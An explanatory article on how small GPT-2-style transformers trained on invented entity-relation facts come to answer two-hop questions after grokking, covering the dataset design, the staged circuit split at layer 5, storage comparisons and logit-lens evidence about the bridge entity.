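# How small transformers answer two-hop questions in stages: the circuit that forms after grokking

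## The task, the data and the model

Answering a two-hop question requires combining two facts. For example, if Ana's teacher is Bo and Bo's neighbour is Cy, then the neighbour of Ana's teacher is Cy. A person works this out by thinking of Bo first. A language model that has to answer immediately, without first writing "Bo", often gets such questions wrong even when it states both facts correctly on their own. Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2023.

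In May 2024, a group at Ohio State University and Carnegie Mellon University described conditions under which the gap closes, at least in part. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, only on invented facts and questions that chain two of them. The models first memorized the training set. Much later in the same run, they began to answer chained questions that were not in it. The group concluded that by then the lower layers were finding the entity in the middle of the chain and the upper layers were applying the second relation to it. The NeurIPS conference published the study later that year as *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*.

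The task needs a few terms. An atomic fact is a single triple of entity, relation and entity, such as (Ana, teacher, Bo). Two atomic facts form a chain when the second begins with the entity that ends the first, and one rule covers every such chain:

(h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) imply (h, r1, r2, t)

Here h is the head entity (Ana), b the bridge entity (Bo) and t the tail entity (Cy), while r1 and r2 are the two relations, teacher and neighbour. The right-hand side of the rule is a two-hop fact. A question gives h, r1 and r2 but not b, and the model must answer with t. The first hop goes from h and r1 to b, and the second goes from b and r2 to t. The training data contain only instances of the rule, so the model has to learn the rule from those.

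### How a transformer arrives at an answer

A transformer's input is made up of units called tokens. Wang and colleagues gave every entity and every relation its own token, so the question about Ana is three tokens long: Ana, teacher, neighbour. We call the three positions h, r1 and r2, after the roles of their tokens.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Eight layers then operate on these vectors in turn. Each layer adds to the vectors rather than overwriting them, so what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which layers pass information to one another.

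Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Twelve attention heads work in parallel in each layer, each with its own weights. For every position, a head computes a set of weights over the available positions, forms a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to that position's vector. A head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a paper about tracing data flow through language models, builds its theory on this fact.

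Write S[i, p] for the vector at position p after layer i, with S[0, p] for the input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer i computes

M[i, p] = S[i−1, p] + Attention_i(S[i−1, q] for all q up to p)

S[i, p] = M[i, p] + MLP_i(M[i, p])

For a two-hop question, this gives a grid of 27 states, with nine levels at each of three positions. The model computes its answer from the last state, S[8, r2]. It compares this vector with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, converts the resulting scores into probabilities, and picks the most probable token.

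The architecture alone restricts how a model can get from Ana to Cy. Nothing at the position of "teacher" can depend on "neighbour", because "neighbour" comes later. The vectors S[i, h] and S[i, r1] are therefore the same in every question that begins with Ana and teacher, including the two-token input that asks only for Ana's teacher. So the model can combine the second relation with the result of the first hop only at the last position. Attention in layer 8 reads the vectors that layer 7 outputs, so S[8, r1] comes too late to affect the answer. If the model goes through Bo, it must identify Bo early enough for the remaining layers to look up Bo's neighbour.

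Training on the atomic fact (Ana, teacher, Bo) pushes the model to produce Bo at S[8, r1]. The first two positions are the same in both kinds of question, so Bo should also be there when "neighbour" follows. This doesn't show how early Bo appears or whether the last position uses it.

### The facts and the chains

Wang and colleagues generated their facts as a random graph with 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 different randomly chosen relations, and each of these points to another randomly chosen entity. This gives 40,000 atomic facts, and the model trains on all of them.

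The experimenters then randomly split the atomic facts into 95% in-distribution (ID) and 5% out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the dataset for *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, report 38,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. Despite their name, OOD facts are in the training set and involve the same entities and relations as ID facts. But they appear in training only on their own, whereas ID facts also appear inside training chains.

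Every entity has 20 outgoing relations, so each atomic fact is the first hop of 20 two-hop chains, and the graph contains 800,000 chains. These fall into four groups, depending on which side of the 95 to 5 split each of the two facts is on. The sizes below are the averages implied by that split.

| First fact | Second fact | Chains, about | Role in Wang and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
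| ID | ID | 722,000 | a random sample for training, unseen ones for the ID test |
| ID | OOD | 38,000 | none |
| OOD | ID | 38,000 | none |
| OOD | OOD | 2,000 | the OOD test |

The number of ID chains used in training is a choice that matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues describe it with φ, the ratio of training chains to ID atomic facts. φ can be at most about 19, because each ID fact leads on average to 19 other ID facts. Their main accuracy curves use φ = 7.2, which gives 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 training chains, a little under two fifths of those available. Adding the atomic facts brings the training set to 313,600 examples.

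The draw determines how the model trains on this example. If (Ana, teacher, Bo) and (Bo, neighbour, Cy) are both ID facts, the chain "Ana, teacher, neighbour" may be in the training set, where the model sees it repeatedly with its answer, or it may be held back. If it is held back, the model still trains on other chains that use one or the other of these facts, such as one that asks for a different relation of Ana's teacher. If both are OOD facts, the model trains repeatedly on each fact alone and never on a chain that uses either.

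### The model and its training

The network is a shallower version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 8 layers, a width of 768 and 12 attention heads per layer. Wang and colleagues train it from random weights. In the standard GPT-2 layout, the eight layers have about 57 million weights, or about 180 per training example. The model therefore has ample room to store each answer separately, and nothing in the architecture forces it to learn a cleverer method.

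At each training step, the AdamW optimizer uses 512 examples to shift all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the right answers more probable. One pass through the data takes a little over 600 steps. The learning rate, which controls the size of the shifts, rises to 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps.

AdamW also applies weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.1. At every step it shrinks each weight by a small fraction, so a weight stays large only if training on the examples keeps restoring it. The fraction is the coefficient times the learning rate, or one part in 100,000 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. If the learning rate stays at that value, a weight that training does not restore loses about 13% of its size in 14,000 steps and shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size after 700,000. Wang and colleagues found that stronger decay makes the late improvement come sooner, and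 weaker decay later.

The quantity that training reduces, the loss, depends on the answer alone. For a two-hop example it is

loss = −log P(t given h, r1, r2)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct tail entity. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, call this the answer-only loss and contrast it with the training of ordinary language models, which have to predict every token of a text from those before it. The difference is not a technicality here. Under the ordinary loss the model would also have to guess "neighbour" after "Ana, teacher", although nothing in those two tokens determines which relation comes next. With 7.2 training chains for each ID fact, a relation would follow such a pair about seven times as often as the teacher's name does. The answer-only loss makes no such demand, and the position of "teacher" has only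 one target, Bo, which comes from the atomic fact. Zhang and Chen caution that findings made under this loss need not carry over to models that train on every token.

### Fifty times longer

After about 14,000 steps, or 23 passes through the data, the model answers more than 99% of its training examples correctly, atomic facts and chains alike. Up to that point, its accuracy on ID chains outside the training set never exceeds 9.2%. This is well above blind guessing among 2,000 entities, but far too low for a model that has learned the rule.

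Training would usually stop at this point, because the model has fitted its data and has little error left to correct. Wang and colleagues continued training, and accuracy on the unseen ID chains kept rising. It came close to 100% around step 700,000, after roughly 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training set. By then the model had gone through the same 313,600 examples more than a thousand times.

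Such late generalization is called grokking, a name that comes from *Grokking* by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022). They trained a two-layer transformer to fill in tables of arithmetic operations and likewise computed the loss on the answer only. In their best-known run, the model trained on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) credit Wang and colleagues with first observing the same shift in multi-hop reasoning.

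Accuracy on the OOD chains, by contrast, is zero when the model has fitted the training set and remains zero after it has mastered the ID chains, up to 2 million steps, when Wang and colleagues stopped. Throughout, the model correctly answers questions about each of the two underlying facts separately. Between steps 14,000 and 700,000, it evidently learns something less general than the rule above, which holds for every entity and every relation.

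How long the delay lasts depends on φ. Wang and colleagues tried six values from 3.6 to 18.0, and the more chains the training set contained per fact, the sooner the model generalized. At 18.0, where about 95% of all ID chains are in the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones reached 96.7% before the model had even finished fitting the training data, so there was no late rise to speak of. The delay is therefore a product of the data mix and not a fixed stage through which such models must pass. Sheer quantity of data mattered much less. With φ at 9.0, graphs of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities gave nearly the same gap between the training curve and the test curve, if one counts in passes through the data. Larger models needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern. (For their measurements inside the model Wang and colleagues used φ = 9.0, which means 342,000 training chains, so the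 accuracy curves and the internal measurements come from slightly different runs.)

The basic observation seems secure, since other groups have obtained the same curves. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, each trained GPT-2-style models on data of this design. In both studies, the models memorized quickly, improved on unseen ID chains only later, and failed when both facts were OOD. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, worked mostly with a graph of only 200 entities and 20 relations. Accuracy on OOD chains also stayed near zero there with the original kind of training data.

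The first two groups also tested the mixed chains that Wang and colleagues had left out. Accuracy eventually improves on chains with an OOD fact in the first hop and an ID fact in the second, though later than on pure ID chains, but it never improves on chains with the OOD fact in the second hop. The zero accuracy on OOD chains is therefore due to a failure at the second hop.

### Why invented facts

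Data of this kind are deliberately artificial. When a large language model correctly states the birth year of a president's wife from a question that mentions only the president, it may have found the wife first and then her birth year. It may also have memorized the connection from a sentence that states it directly, or from a page that lists the president and the year side by side. Ye and colleagues criticize studies of ready-made language models in general on these grounds, because one can hardly tell reasoning from memorization when the training data are opaque. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues add that training data increasingly include test questions.

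When a model starts from random weights and trains on a known list, the experimenter can check whether "Ana, teacher, neighbour" was on the list. If it was not, a correct answer cannot be recall of that chain. The random graph also gives the model little to guess from. In real life, a teacher's neighbour probably lives in the same town as the pupil, and a model could exploit such regularities without identifying the teacher. In the invented world, Ana's teacher, Bo, and Bo's neighbour, Cy, are each chosen at random. A model could occasionally guess Cy by luck, but luck could not explain correct answers on nearly all of the unseen chains.

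This abstract setting differs from practice, where names usually take several tokens, facts come in many wordings, and relations are full of patterns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that firm conclusions about an abstract setting are worth more than doubtful ones about a realistic setting. That seems right for a question about mechanism, though it remains unclear how much of the result applies to the models people use.

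Accuracy can rule out recall, but it cannot show what replaced it. Suppose the training data includes the chain "Ana, teacher, neighbour", and the model correctly answers Cy at both step 14,000 and step 700,000. At the earlier step, it fails on most chains of the same form that were not in its training data. At the later step, it gets almost all of them right, so the way it reaches Cy may have changed too. It may at first have memorized a direct association from the three tokens to Cy, without using Bo, Ana's teacher. Later, it may first find Bo and then apply the second relation to Bo. Testing whether this change occurred requires examining the 27 states between the question and the answer.

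## The staged circuit, compared with stored answers and a reused lookup

A model could get from "Ana, teacher, neighbour" to Cy by at least three methods, and each requires its weights to store something different. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, write the methods as functions. For a question with head entity h and relations r1 and r2, they are:

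| Method | Formula | What the weights store |
|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | table(h, r1, r2) = t | one entry for each chain |
| Two lookups | f2(f1(h, r1), r2) = t | atomic facts, in two separate stores |
| Reused lookup | f(f(h, r1), r2) = t | atomic facts, in one store |

The table of answers uses all three tokens together as a key. One entry maps "Ana, teacher, neighbour" to Cy without involving Bo. The entries are independent, so an entry for "Ana, teacher, brother" doesn't help answer "Ana, teacher, neighbour".

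A lookup takes one entity and one relation and returns an entity. If a lookup f contains every atomic fact, then f(Ana, teacher) = Bo and f(Bo, neighbour) = Cy. The reused lookup runs f on Ana and teacher to get Bo, then runs f again on Bo and neighbour to get Cy. Either hop can use any fact in f.

With two lookups, f1 handles the first hop and f2 the second. They agree on every fact that both contain, but they need not contain the same facts. Suppose f1 includes (Bo, neighbour, Cy) and f2 does not. The model can retrieve Ana's teacher, Bo, and it can retrieve Bo's neighbour when the question mentions Bo, but it cannot retrieve the neighbour of Ana's teacher.

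The three designs need very different amounts of storage. If every entity has R relations, a table of all chains has R times as many entries as f. In the graph that Wang and colleagues built, R is 20, so covering every chain takes 800,000 entries in a table, 80,000 in two complete lookups, or 40,000 in one reused lookup.

### Why an ordinary transformer cannot go back

A transformer is well suited to two separate lookups because its layers run in sequence, so early layers can hold f1 and later ones f2. Reusing one lookup is harder because each of the eight layers has its own weights and runs only once per question. Suppose only layers 1 to 5 contain the fact (Bo, neighbour, Cy). They can retrieve it for the question "Bo, neighbour", because Bo is there from the start. For "Ana, teacher, neighbour", the model finds Bo only as those layers finish, and the remaining layers do not contain the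 fact needed to get from Bo to Cy.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that a transformer "cannot 'go back' and reapply" f. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, give a real-world example, a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If only shallow layers store the fact that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, the deeper layers that receive "John Lennon" cannot access it.

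The restriction applies only to depth. Within a layer, the same weights act at every position, so a model can apply one lookup to several entities in parallel. Wang and colleagues trained transformers on a second task, comparing an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. After long training, the lower layers retrieved both values in parallel and the upper layers compared them. One copy of each fact was enough, and the model also succeeded on facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The lookups in a two-hop question can't run in parallel, because the second can't start until the first has produced Bo.

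There is also a problem of format. Bo enters layer 1 as an input embedding when named in a question, but is a vector in the middle of the network when reached by a first hop, and nothing in ordinary training makes the two vectors alike. He and colleagues call this a representational mismatch. Zhang and colleagues measured it by comparing the bridge entity's vector at S[5, r1] with the same entity's vector after layer 1 when it is an input token. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was −0.003 in an ordinary transformer and 0.81 in a model whose top four layers had the same weights as its bottom four.

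Sharing weights in this way makes a reused lookup possible, because the same layers run twice. Wang and colleagues tried it in an appendix to their 2024 paper, and accuracy on OOD chains rose, but much more slowly than on ID chains. Kohli and colleagues ran a block of four layers twice and also got correct answers on OOD chains. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation per question, stayed at zero accuracy on these chains however long they trained it.

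A model could also get around the restriction by writing "Bo" before it answers. The written name becomes an input token, so the lower layers process Bo like any other entity and can apply the facts they already store. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) describes such a two-stage circuit in a model with only two layers, and attributes its success to the reuse of the model's weights. The questions here require an immediate answer, so the model can't use this method.

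The architecture of an ordinary transformer would still allow it to imitate the reused lookup by storing every fact twice, with a complete copy of f in each half. In January 2026, He and colleagues wrote that ordinary transformers appear unable to generalize to OOD chains even with extensive training. In October, Venuto and Venuto got one to do so by changing only its data. They added a second version of every atomic fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, such as "placeholder, Bo, neighbour" with the answer Cy. The placeholder moves Bo to the position that "teacher" has in Ana's question, and "neighbour" to the last position. With this change, accuracy on OOD chains rose from near zero to 100% in their graph of 200 entities. In a graph of the original size, it rose later and had not reached 100% when training ended.

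Position alone was not enough. The model failed on OOD chains when Venuto and Venuto gave only the OOD facts in the new format, and it failed on both ID and OOD chains when they removed all chains from the training data. They suggest that the ID facts, which appear both in chains and behind the placeholder, connect the new format to the second hop that the model has learned from chains. They measured only accuracy, so it remains a guess that the upper layers of this model hold a full set of facts. But the result shows that the failure on OOD chains comes from the architecture and training data together, not from the architecture alone.

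### The circuit, state by state

Wang and colleagues report that their trained model uses two lookups, divided at layer 5. They used causal tracing to produce the diagram below, which omits states and connections that had little effect on the answer. The words in the diagram show what each state contributes to answering Ana's question.

```
                   h           r1            r2

after layer 8                                Cy

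↗  ↑
after layer 5                  Bo        neighbour
                            ↗  ↑             ↑
input             Ana       teacher      neighbour
```

In layers 1 to 5, attention brings information about Ana to the position of "teacher", and these layers retrieve the fact (Ana, teacher, Bo). By the end of layer 5, the hidden state at that position, S[5, r1], encodes Bo.

Meanwhile, little seems to happen at the last position. It can attend to Ana and teacher in every layer, but S[5, r2] still represents "neighbour". Wang and colleagues describe the processing of r2 as delayed. This makes sense for a two-step method, because the model can't use "neighbour" until it has identified Ana's teacher.

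Layers 6 to 8 then combine the two. Attention at the last position can read Bo from S[5, r1] in layer 6, or from later states at the r1 position in layers 7 and 8. The upper layers retrieve (Bo, neighbour, Cy), and S[8, r2] then holds Cy, which the model outputs.

The boundary is at layer 5 in this model, but not in transformers generally. Zhang and colleagues also found it there, but they trained a model of the same depth and width on the same kind of data.

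The upper layers do something quite different when the question is only "Ana, teacher". S[5, r1] is the same vector as before and already contains Bo, so the layers above need only turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear map from the state after layer 5 to the state after layer 8. For atomic questions, the map predicted the final state almost perfectly on held-out examples. It did much worse at the last position of two-hop questions. The poor fit shows that the upper layers do more there than pass on a finished answer, though it does not prove that they are looking up a fact.

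### What makes Bo more than a label

Some of the diagram would be true of any transformer with this architecture. After layer 5, the answer can depend on the question only through S[5, h], S[5, r1] and S[5, r2], because the later layers have nothing else to work with, and S[5, r1] can depend only on Ana and teacher. The staged circuit adds three conditions:

- the upper layers make no important use of S[5, h];
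- S[5, r2] carries r2 but no information about h or r1 that matters to the answer;
- S[5, r1] affects the answer only through the identity of b.

If all three hold, the answer depends on b and r2, and b depends on h and r1. This is the formula f2(f1(h, r1), r2).

The condition about b distinguishes the staged circuit from a table of stored answers. Suppose S[5, r1] records only the pair "Ana, teacher", and layers 6 to 8 contain a table with an entry for that pair together with "neighbour". Information would still flow along the arrows in the diagram, changing S[5, r1] would still change the answer, and S[5, r2] could still hold only "neighbour". But the model would be looking up stored answers, and it would fail on any chain without an entry in the table.

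Ruling this out requires showing that different routes to Bo are interchangeable. Suppose that Dia's coach is also Bo. In a model with the staged circuit, "Dia, coach" and "Ana, teacher" must have the same effect on whatever follows. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls such beginnings functionally equivalent and defines what counts as evidence of equivalence in the training data. If the training set contains "Ana, teacher, brother" and "Dia, coach, brother" with the same answer, the two beginnings behave alike in one shared context. A learner that treats them as equivalent can then use its training on "Dia, coach, neighbour" to answer "Ana, teacher, neighbour".

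Chang and colleagues trained eight-layer GPT-2 models on chains built from two separate random functions over 50 tokens. The models learned to answer unseen chains early when the chains had many shared contexts, and late or only partly when they had few. When one of the hops was missing from the training data, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50. The data included no atomic facts, so the models had to infer from the chains that two first hops lead to the same intermediate answer. Wang and colleagues' model also trains on "Ana, teacher" and "Dia, coach" separately, with the answer Bo for both, which gives it more direct evidence that the two are equivalent.

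### The same answer from a table

A model with a table of answers would answer Ana's question with a single lookup. Its last position can read from both earlier positions in layer 1, so it could combine Ana, teacher and neighbour into one key almost immediately and retrieve Cy at any later layer. S[5, r2] would then probably contain a mixture of all three tokens, or even Cy. Bo would still appear at the position of "teacher", but the last position would not use that information.

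The table would also store the same answers repeatedly. With φ at 9.0, each ID fact is the second hop of nine training chains on average. If nine training chains pass through Bo and end at his neighbour, Cy, the table stores Cy nine times, under nine different keys. The staged circuit needs only one copy of (Bo, neighbour, Cy) in the upper layers for all nine chains and any unseen chain with the same second hop.

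Wang and colleagues found that S[5, r1] had very little influence on the answer when the model had just fitted its training set. They infer that the model was then "very likely mostly memorizing" its training chains. "Mostly" seems right, because a model that only stored answers could not reach the 9.2% accuracy on unseen chains that the run with φ at 7.2 had by then. Guessing from the second relation would not explain that accuracy either. Each relation occurs in about 200 atomic facts, so a guess among the entities it leads to would be right about once in 200 attempts. The early model therefore probably did some composition, or had a partial substitute for it, alongside many stored answers.

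### Counting the facts

Wang and colleagues compare the two solutions by the number of facts that each must store to fit the training data. The memorizing solution needs all 40,000 atomic facts, since the model must answer those too, plus one entry for every training chain. With φ at 9.0, this comes to

40,000 + 9.0 × 38,000 = 382,000

The staged circuit needs all 40,000 atomic facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of those that serve as second hops in training chains. The 2,000 OOD facts never serve as second hops, so the upper layers need at most 38,000 facts, for a total of at most 78,000.

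| φ | Training chains | Facts in the memorizing solution | Facts in the staged circuit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 80,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 80,000 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 382,000 | 80,000 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 |

The memorizing solution must store more facts with every added chain, while the staged circuit never stores more than a fixed number. The two would store about the same amount at a φ of roughly 1, far below any value that Wang and colleagues tried. A reused lookup would store only 40,000 facts at any φ, so an ordinary transformer learns the second most compact of the three solutions.

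This comparison assumes that the number of facts is a fair measure of a solution's complexity. Wang and colleagues use it as a proxy because, they argue, the rest of each circuit becomes negligible as the number of facts grows. This is plausible for large differences, such as the factor of nearly five here. But a network does not store its facts in separate slots of equal size, so an entry keyed on three tokens may add more or less complexity than one keyed on two. The count also leaves out the work of moving Bo from one position to another in a form that the upper layers can use. It therefore supports the claim that the staged circuit is simpler, but does not show by how much.

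The count also doesn't show that the model needs to save space, since its weights have ample room for either solution. If the model ends up with the solution that takes less space, something in training, such as weight decay, must favor it.

### What each method can answer

The three methods also differ in which unseen chains they can answer. Johnston and colleagues derived predictions by assuming that a model learns the procedure perfectly and that training determines only which facts go into each store. The table below follows their reasoning, with one change to the row on first hops, and adds the results for ordinary transformers trained on the original kind of data. In every row, the model has trained on both atomic facts separately.

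| The chain in the test | Table of answers | Two lookups | Reused lookup | Result in ordinary transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was itself in training | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| is new, but other training chains use both hops in the same roles | no | yes | yes | yes, usually after long training |
| has a first hop that no training chain uses | no | only if the atomic fact reaches f1 | yes | mixed |
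| has a second hop that no training chain uses | no | no | yes | no |
| has two hops that no training chain uses | no | no | yes | no |

The results fit two separate lookups best. A table of answers cannot explain success on new chains, and a reused lookup would not fail when the second-hop fact did not appear in any training chain. On the staged-circuit account, the model fails on those chains because the lower layers find Bo but the upper layers have no copy of the fact about his neighbour. Wang and colleagues confirmed that, in OOD chains, S[5, r1] still represents the bridge entity and S[5, r2] the second relation. Kohli and colleagues found that their ordinary eight-layer model could recover the bridge entity in OOD chains but could not complete the second hop.

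For the row on first hops, Johnston and colleagues predicted that a model with two lookups would fail, because only training chains would put a fact into f1. They tested this with invented profiles of between 1,000 and 250,000 people and small transformers of up to 15 million weights. Every fact appeared in training as a one-hop question, but they left particular people, relations, first hops, second hops or complete questions out of all the two-hop training questions. The models that had learned to compose answered the held-out complete questions but, as predicted, failed whenever a part of either hop was missing from the training chains.

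But the models that Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained do eventually handle new first hops, probably because of how the questions are formatted. In their data, as in Wang and colleagues', the two-hop question begins with the full atomic question, so training on the atomic question directly changes the state that the second hop reads. Johnston and colleagues wrote their questions in English, such as "What was Ana's teacher?" and "What was Ana's teacher's neighbour?". These two texts diverge after "teacher", so a model can answer the shorter question by retrieving Bo at the question mark, without retrieving him at "teacher", where the longer question requires him.

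This would reconcile the findings, although the models also differed in size and depth. Even the shared beginning isn't always enough. When Ye and colleagues varied the share of ID facts, the model learned to handle new first hops at 80%, but not at 50% or 30%. Training on an atomic fact puts Bo at the right position, but not necessarily in a form the upper layers can use.

### How to tell the staged circuit from stored answers

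The staged circuit also makes claims about particular states, and these lead to predictions that experimenters can test inside the model.

If the circuit is real, Bo should be present at S[5, r1] when the model answers Ana's question. Finding Bo there would be weak evidence on its own, because training on atomic facts could put Bo there even in a model that relies on stored answers.

Replacing S[5, r1] with the corresponding state from another question should therefore also change the answer. In a model that maps the three tokens directly to Cy, the replacement should make little difference. An unchanged answer would rule out the staged circuit, but a changed answer would still be consistent with a table that uses "Ana, teacher" as part of its key.

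The second relation should stay separate until the middle layers. If we replace Ana with somebody else, S[5, r2] should still represent "neighbour", whereas it would probably change in a model that builds a three-token key early.

The most informative prediction is that the state for Bo should be interchangeable between questions. If S[5, r1] from "Dia, coach, brother" is put into "Ana, teacher, neighbour", the answer should still be Cy, since both states stand for Bo. If the state for Bo is put into a question about somebody else's employer, the model should name Bo's employer. A table would not be expected to give these answers, because each entry belongs to a particular combination of head entity and relations.

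Finally, the upper layers should contain their own copy of the facts that the second hop needs, separate from the copy in the lower layers. A fact that never serves as a second hop in training should then be missing from the upper layers, even if the model can state it when asked about it directly. The duplication should also affect the total amount of information that a model can store, and Johnston and colleagues set out to measure this effect.

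### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram shows states but not the parts of the network that produce them. The eight layers contain 96 attention heads and, in the standard GPT-2 layout, 24,576 hidden MLP units. Wang and colleagues describe what these components achieve together between layers 0 and 5 and between layers 5 and 8, but not which heads carry Bo to the last position or which units hold the fact about his neighbour.

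*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) gives a finer description of how a three-layer transformer answers two-hop questions when it finds the facts in the prompt instead of in its weights. Removing all the MLPs hardly affected the model's accuracy, so the analysis could concentrate on attention. In the first layer, for example, each token that ends a fact attends to the token that begins it and copies that token's information to its own position. The result probably doesn't carry over to Ana's question, because that prompt contains no facts to copy and the model has to retrieve them from its weights.

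At least two arrangements of the second hop would fit the diagram. Attention might bring Bo to the last position, where an MLP looks up the fact for "Bo" and "neighbour" together. Or the MLPs in layers 6 and 7 might first add the answers for all 20 of Bo's relations at the position of "teacher", and attention at the last position might then select the one for "neighbour". Both arrangements keep (Bo, neighbour, Cy) in the weights above layer 5 and make the answer depend on S[5, r1] and S[5, r2]. Telling them apart would require experiments on individual heads and MLPs.

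## What the logit lens shows about the bridge entity

If a model answers Ana's question with the staged circuit, S[5, r1] stands for Bo. But S[5, r1] is a list of 768 numbers, so to check this we need a way to translate the list into tokens. Most studies of these models use the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Researchers treat a state from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and see which token the model would produce from it.

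For the state at layer i and position p, the lens gives each token x the probability

P(x) = softmax(E · LN(S[i, p])) at x

Here E is the output embedding, a table with one row of 768 numbers per token, and LN is the model's final normalization, which brings the state to a standard scale. Multiplying by E gives every token a score. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results add up to 1.

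At layer 8, the lens gives the model's output. At a lower layer, it gives the output the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, points out that the lens involves no training. A separately trained probe might learn to extract Bo from a state in some unusual format, whereas a token that ranks high under the lens is already in the format the model uses to produce its answers.

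Wang and colleagues tracked ranks instead of probabilities. For each question, they ranked the tokens by their lens scores and took the reciprocal of the correct token's rank. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. Suppose the right bridge entity comes first in one question, second in another and tenth in a third. The MRR is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.53

An MRR of 1 means that the right entity always comes first, while a random ordering of 2,000 entities would give about 0.004. Only the top few places matter much, since falling from first to second lowers a question's score by 0.5, while falling from 100th to 200th lowers it by only 0.005.

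### Two curves during grokking

Wang and colleagues applied the lens to 300 chains from the training set, at checkpoints from when the model had fitted its training data to the end of grokking. The model answers training chains correctly throughout, so a change in the readings means that the model has changed how it arrives at the same answers.

At S[5, r2], the second relation ("neighbour") rose in the ranking during grokking. At S[5, r1], the bridge entity (Bo) ranked high throughout.

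S[5, r1] is the same vector as in the atomic question of who Ana's teacher is, so applying the lens to it gives an early version of the answer to that question. This is why the curve for Bo stays flat, even if the model begins by recalling stored answers and only later goes through Bo.

By the start of grokking, the model answers atomic questions almost perfectly. Whenever it answers "Ana, teacher" correctly, Bo ranks first at S[8, r1] by definition, so the only new information from the lens is that Bo already ranks high at layer 5. The flat curve therefore isn't evidence that the model uses Bo to reach Cy.

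Ye and colleagues use this shared state to explain why atomic facts speed up generalization. Training on (Ana, teacher, Bo) restricts the state at "teacher" to a region from which the model can produce the name "Bo", which leaves fewer possibilities when the model learns to handle chains. Without such training, the bridge entity may not be readable. When Chang and colleagues trained models only on complete chains, the intermediate states matched no token in the vocabulary.

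An experiment by Ye and colleagues makes it more informative to find a bridge entity that the logit lens can read. They removed some ID facts, such as (Ana, teacher, Bo), from the atomic training examples but kept the chains that pass through them. They also kept other atomic facts that lead to the same entity, such as (Dia, coach, Bo). When asked for Ana's teacher, the model still answered Bo, and it learned to do so at the same time as it learned to answer unseen ID chains.

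No training example gave Bo as the answer to "Ana, teacher", and the chains that begin with those tokens give only their final answers, so memorized answers would not explain this result. The model must have learned from the chains that "Ana, teacher" leads to the same entity as "Dia, coach". In this experiment the bridge becomes readable when the model generalizes, whereas in Wang and colleagues' model it was readable long before generalization.

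The rising curve for "neighbour" is also more informative about grokking than the flat curve for Bo. The right answer is always an entity, so training never rewards the model for making a relation readable. "Neighbour" is probably readable at the last position because it is the input there. The standard GPT-2 layout uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so the logit lens tends to decode a state that is still mostly its input vector as the input token.

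A low rank for "neighbour" at layer 5 suggests that the lower layers have added a lot of other information to that position, as they would if they combined Ana, teacher and neighbour into a single key. A high rank suggests that they have left the position mostly unchanged. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise, together with their causal measurements, as a sign that the second hop is forming in the upper layers. The lens alone cannot distinguish this from stored answers fading from the lower layers.

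### Reading the bridge in three phases of training

Ye and colleagues measured how often the lens gives the right bridge entity at S[5, r1] in three phases of training: memorization (phase one), success on unseen ID chains (phase two), and success on chains with an OOD first hop and an ID second hop (phase three). They measured this separately for bridge entities that the model reaches through ID facts and through OOD facts.

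They also read the states in two ways. For a direct reading, they applied the lens to S[5, r1]. For a full-run reading, they copied S[5, r1] into the same position in a randomly chosen question, ran the remaining layers, and decoded the result. The table gives the percentage of bridge entities they recovered.

| First hop | Reading | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID fact | direct | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
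| OOD fact | direct | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| ID fact | full run | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| OOD fact | full run | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

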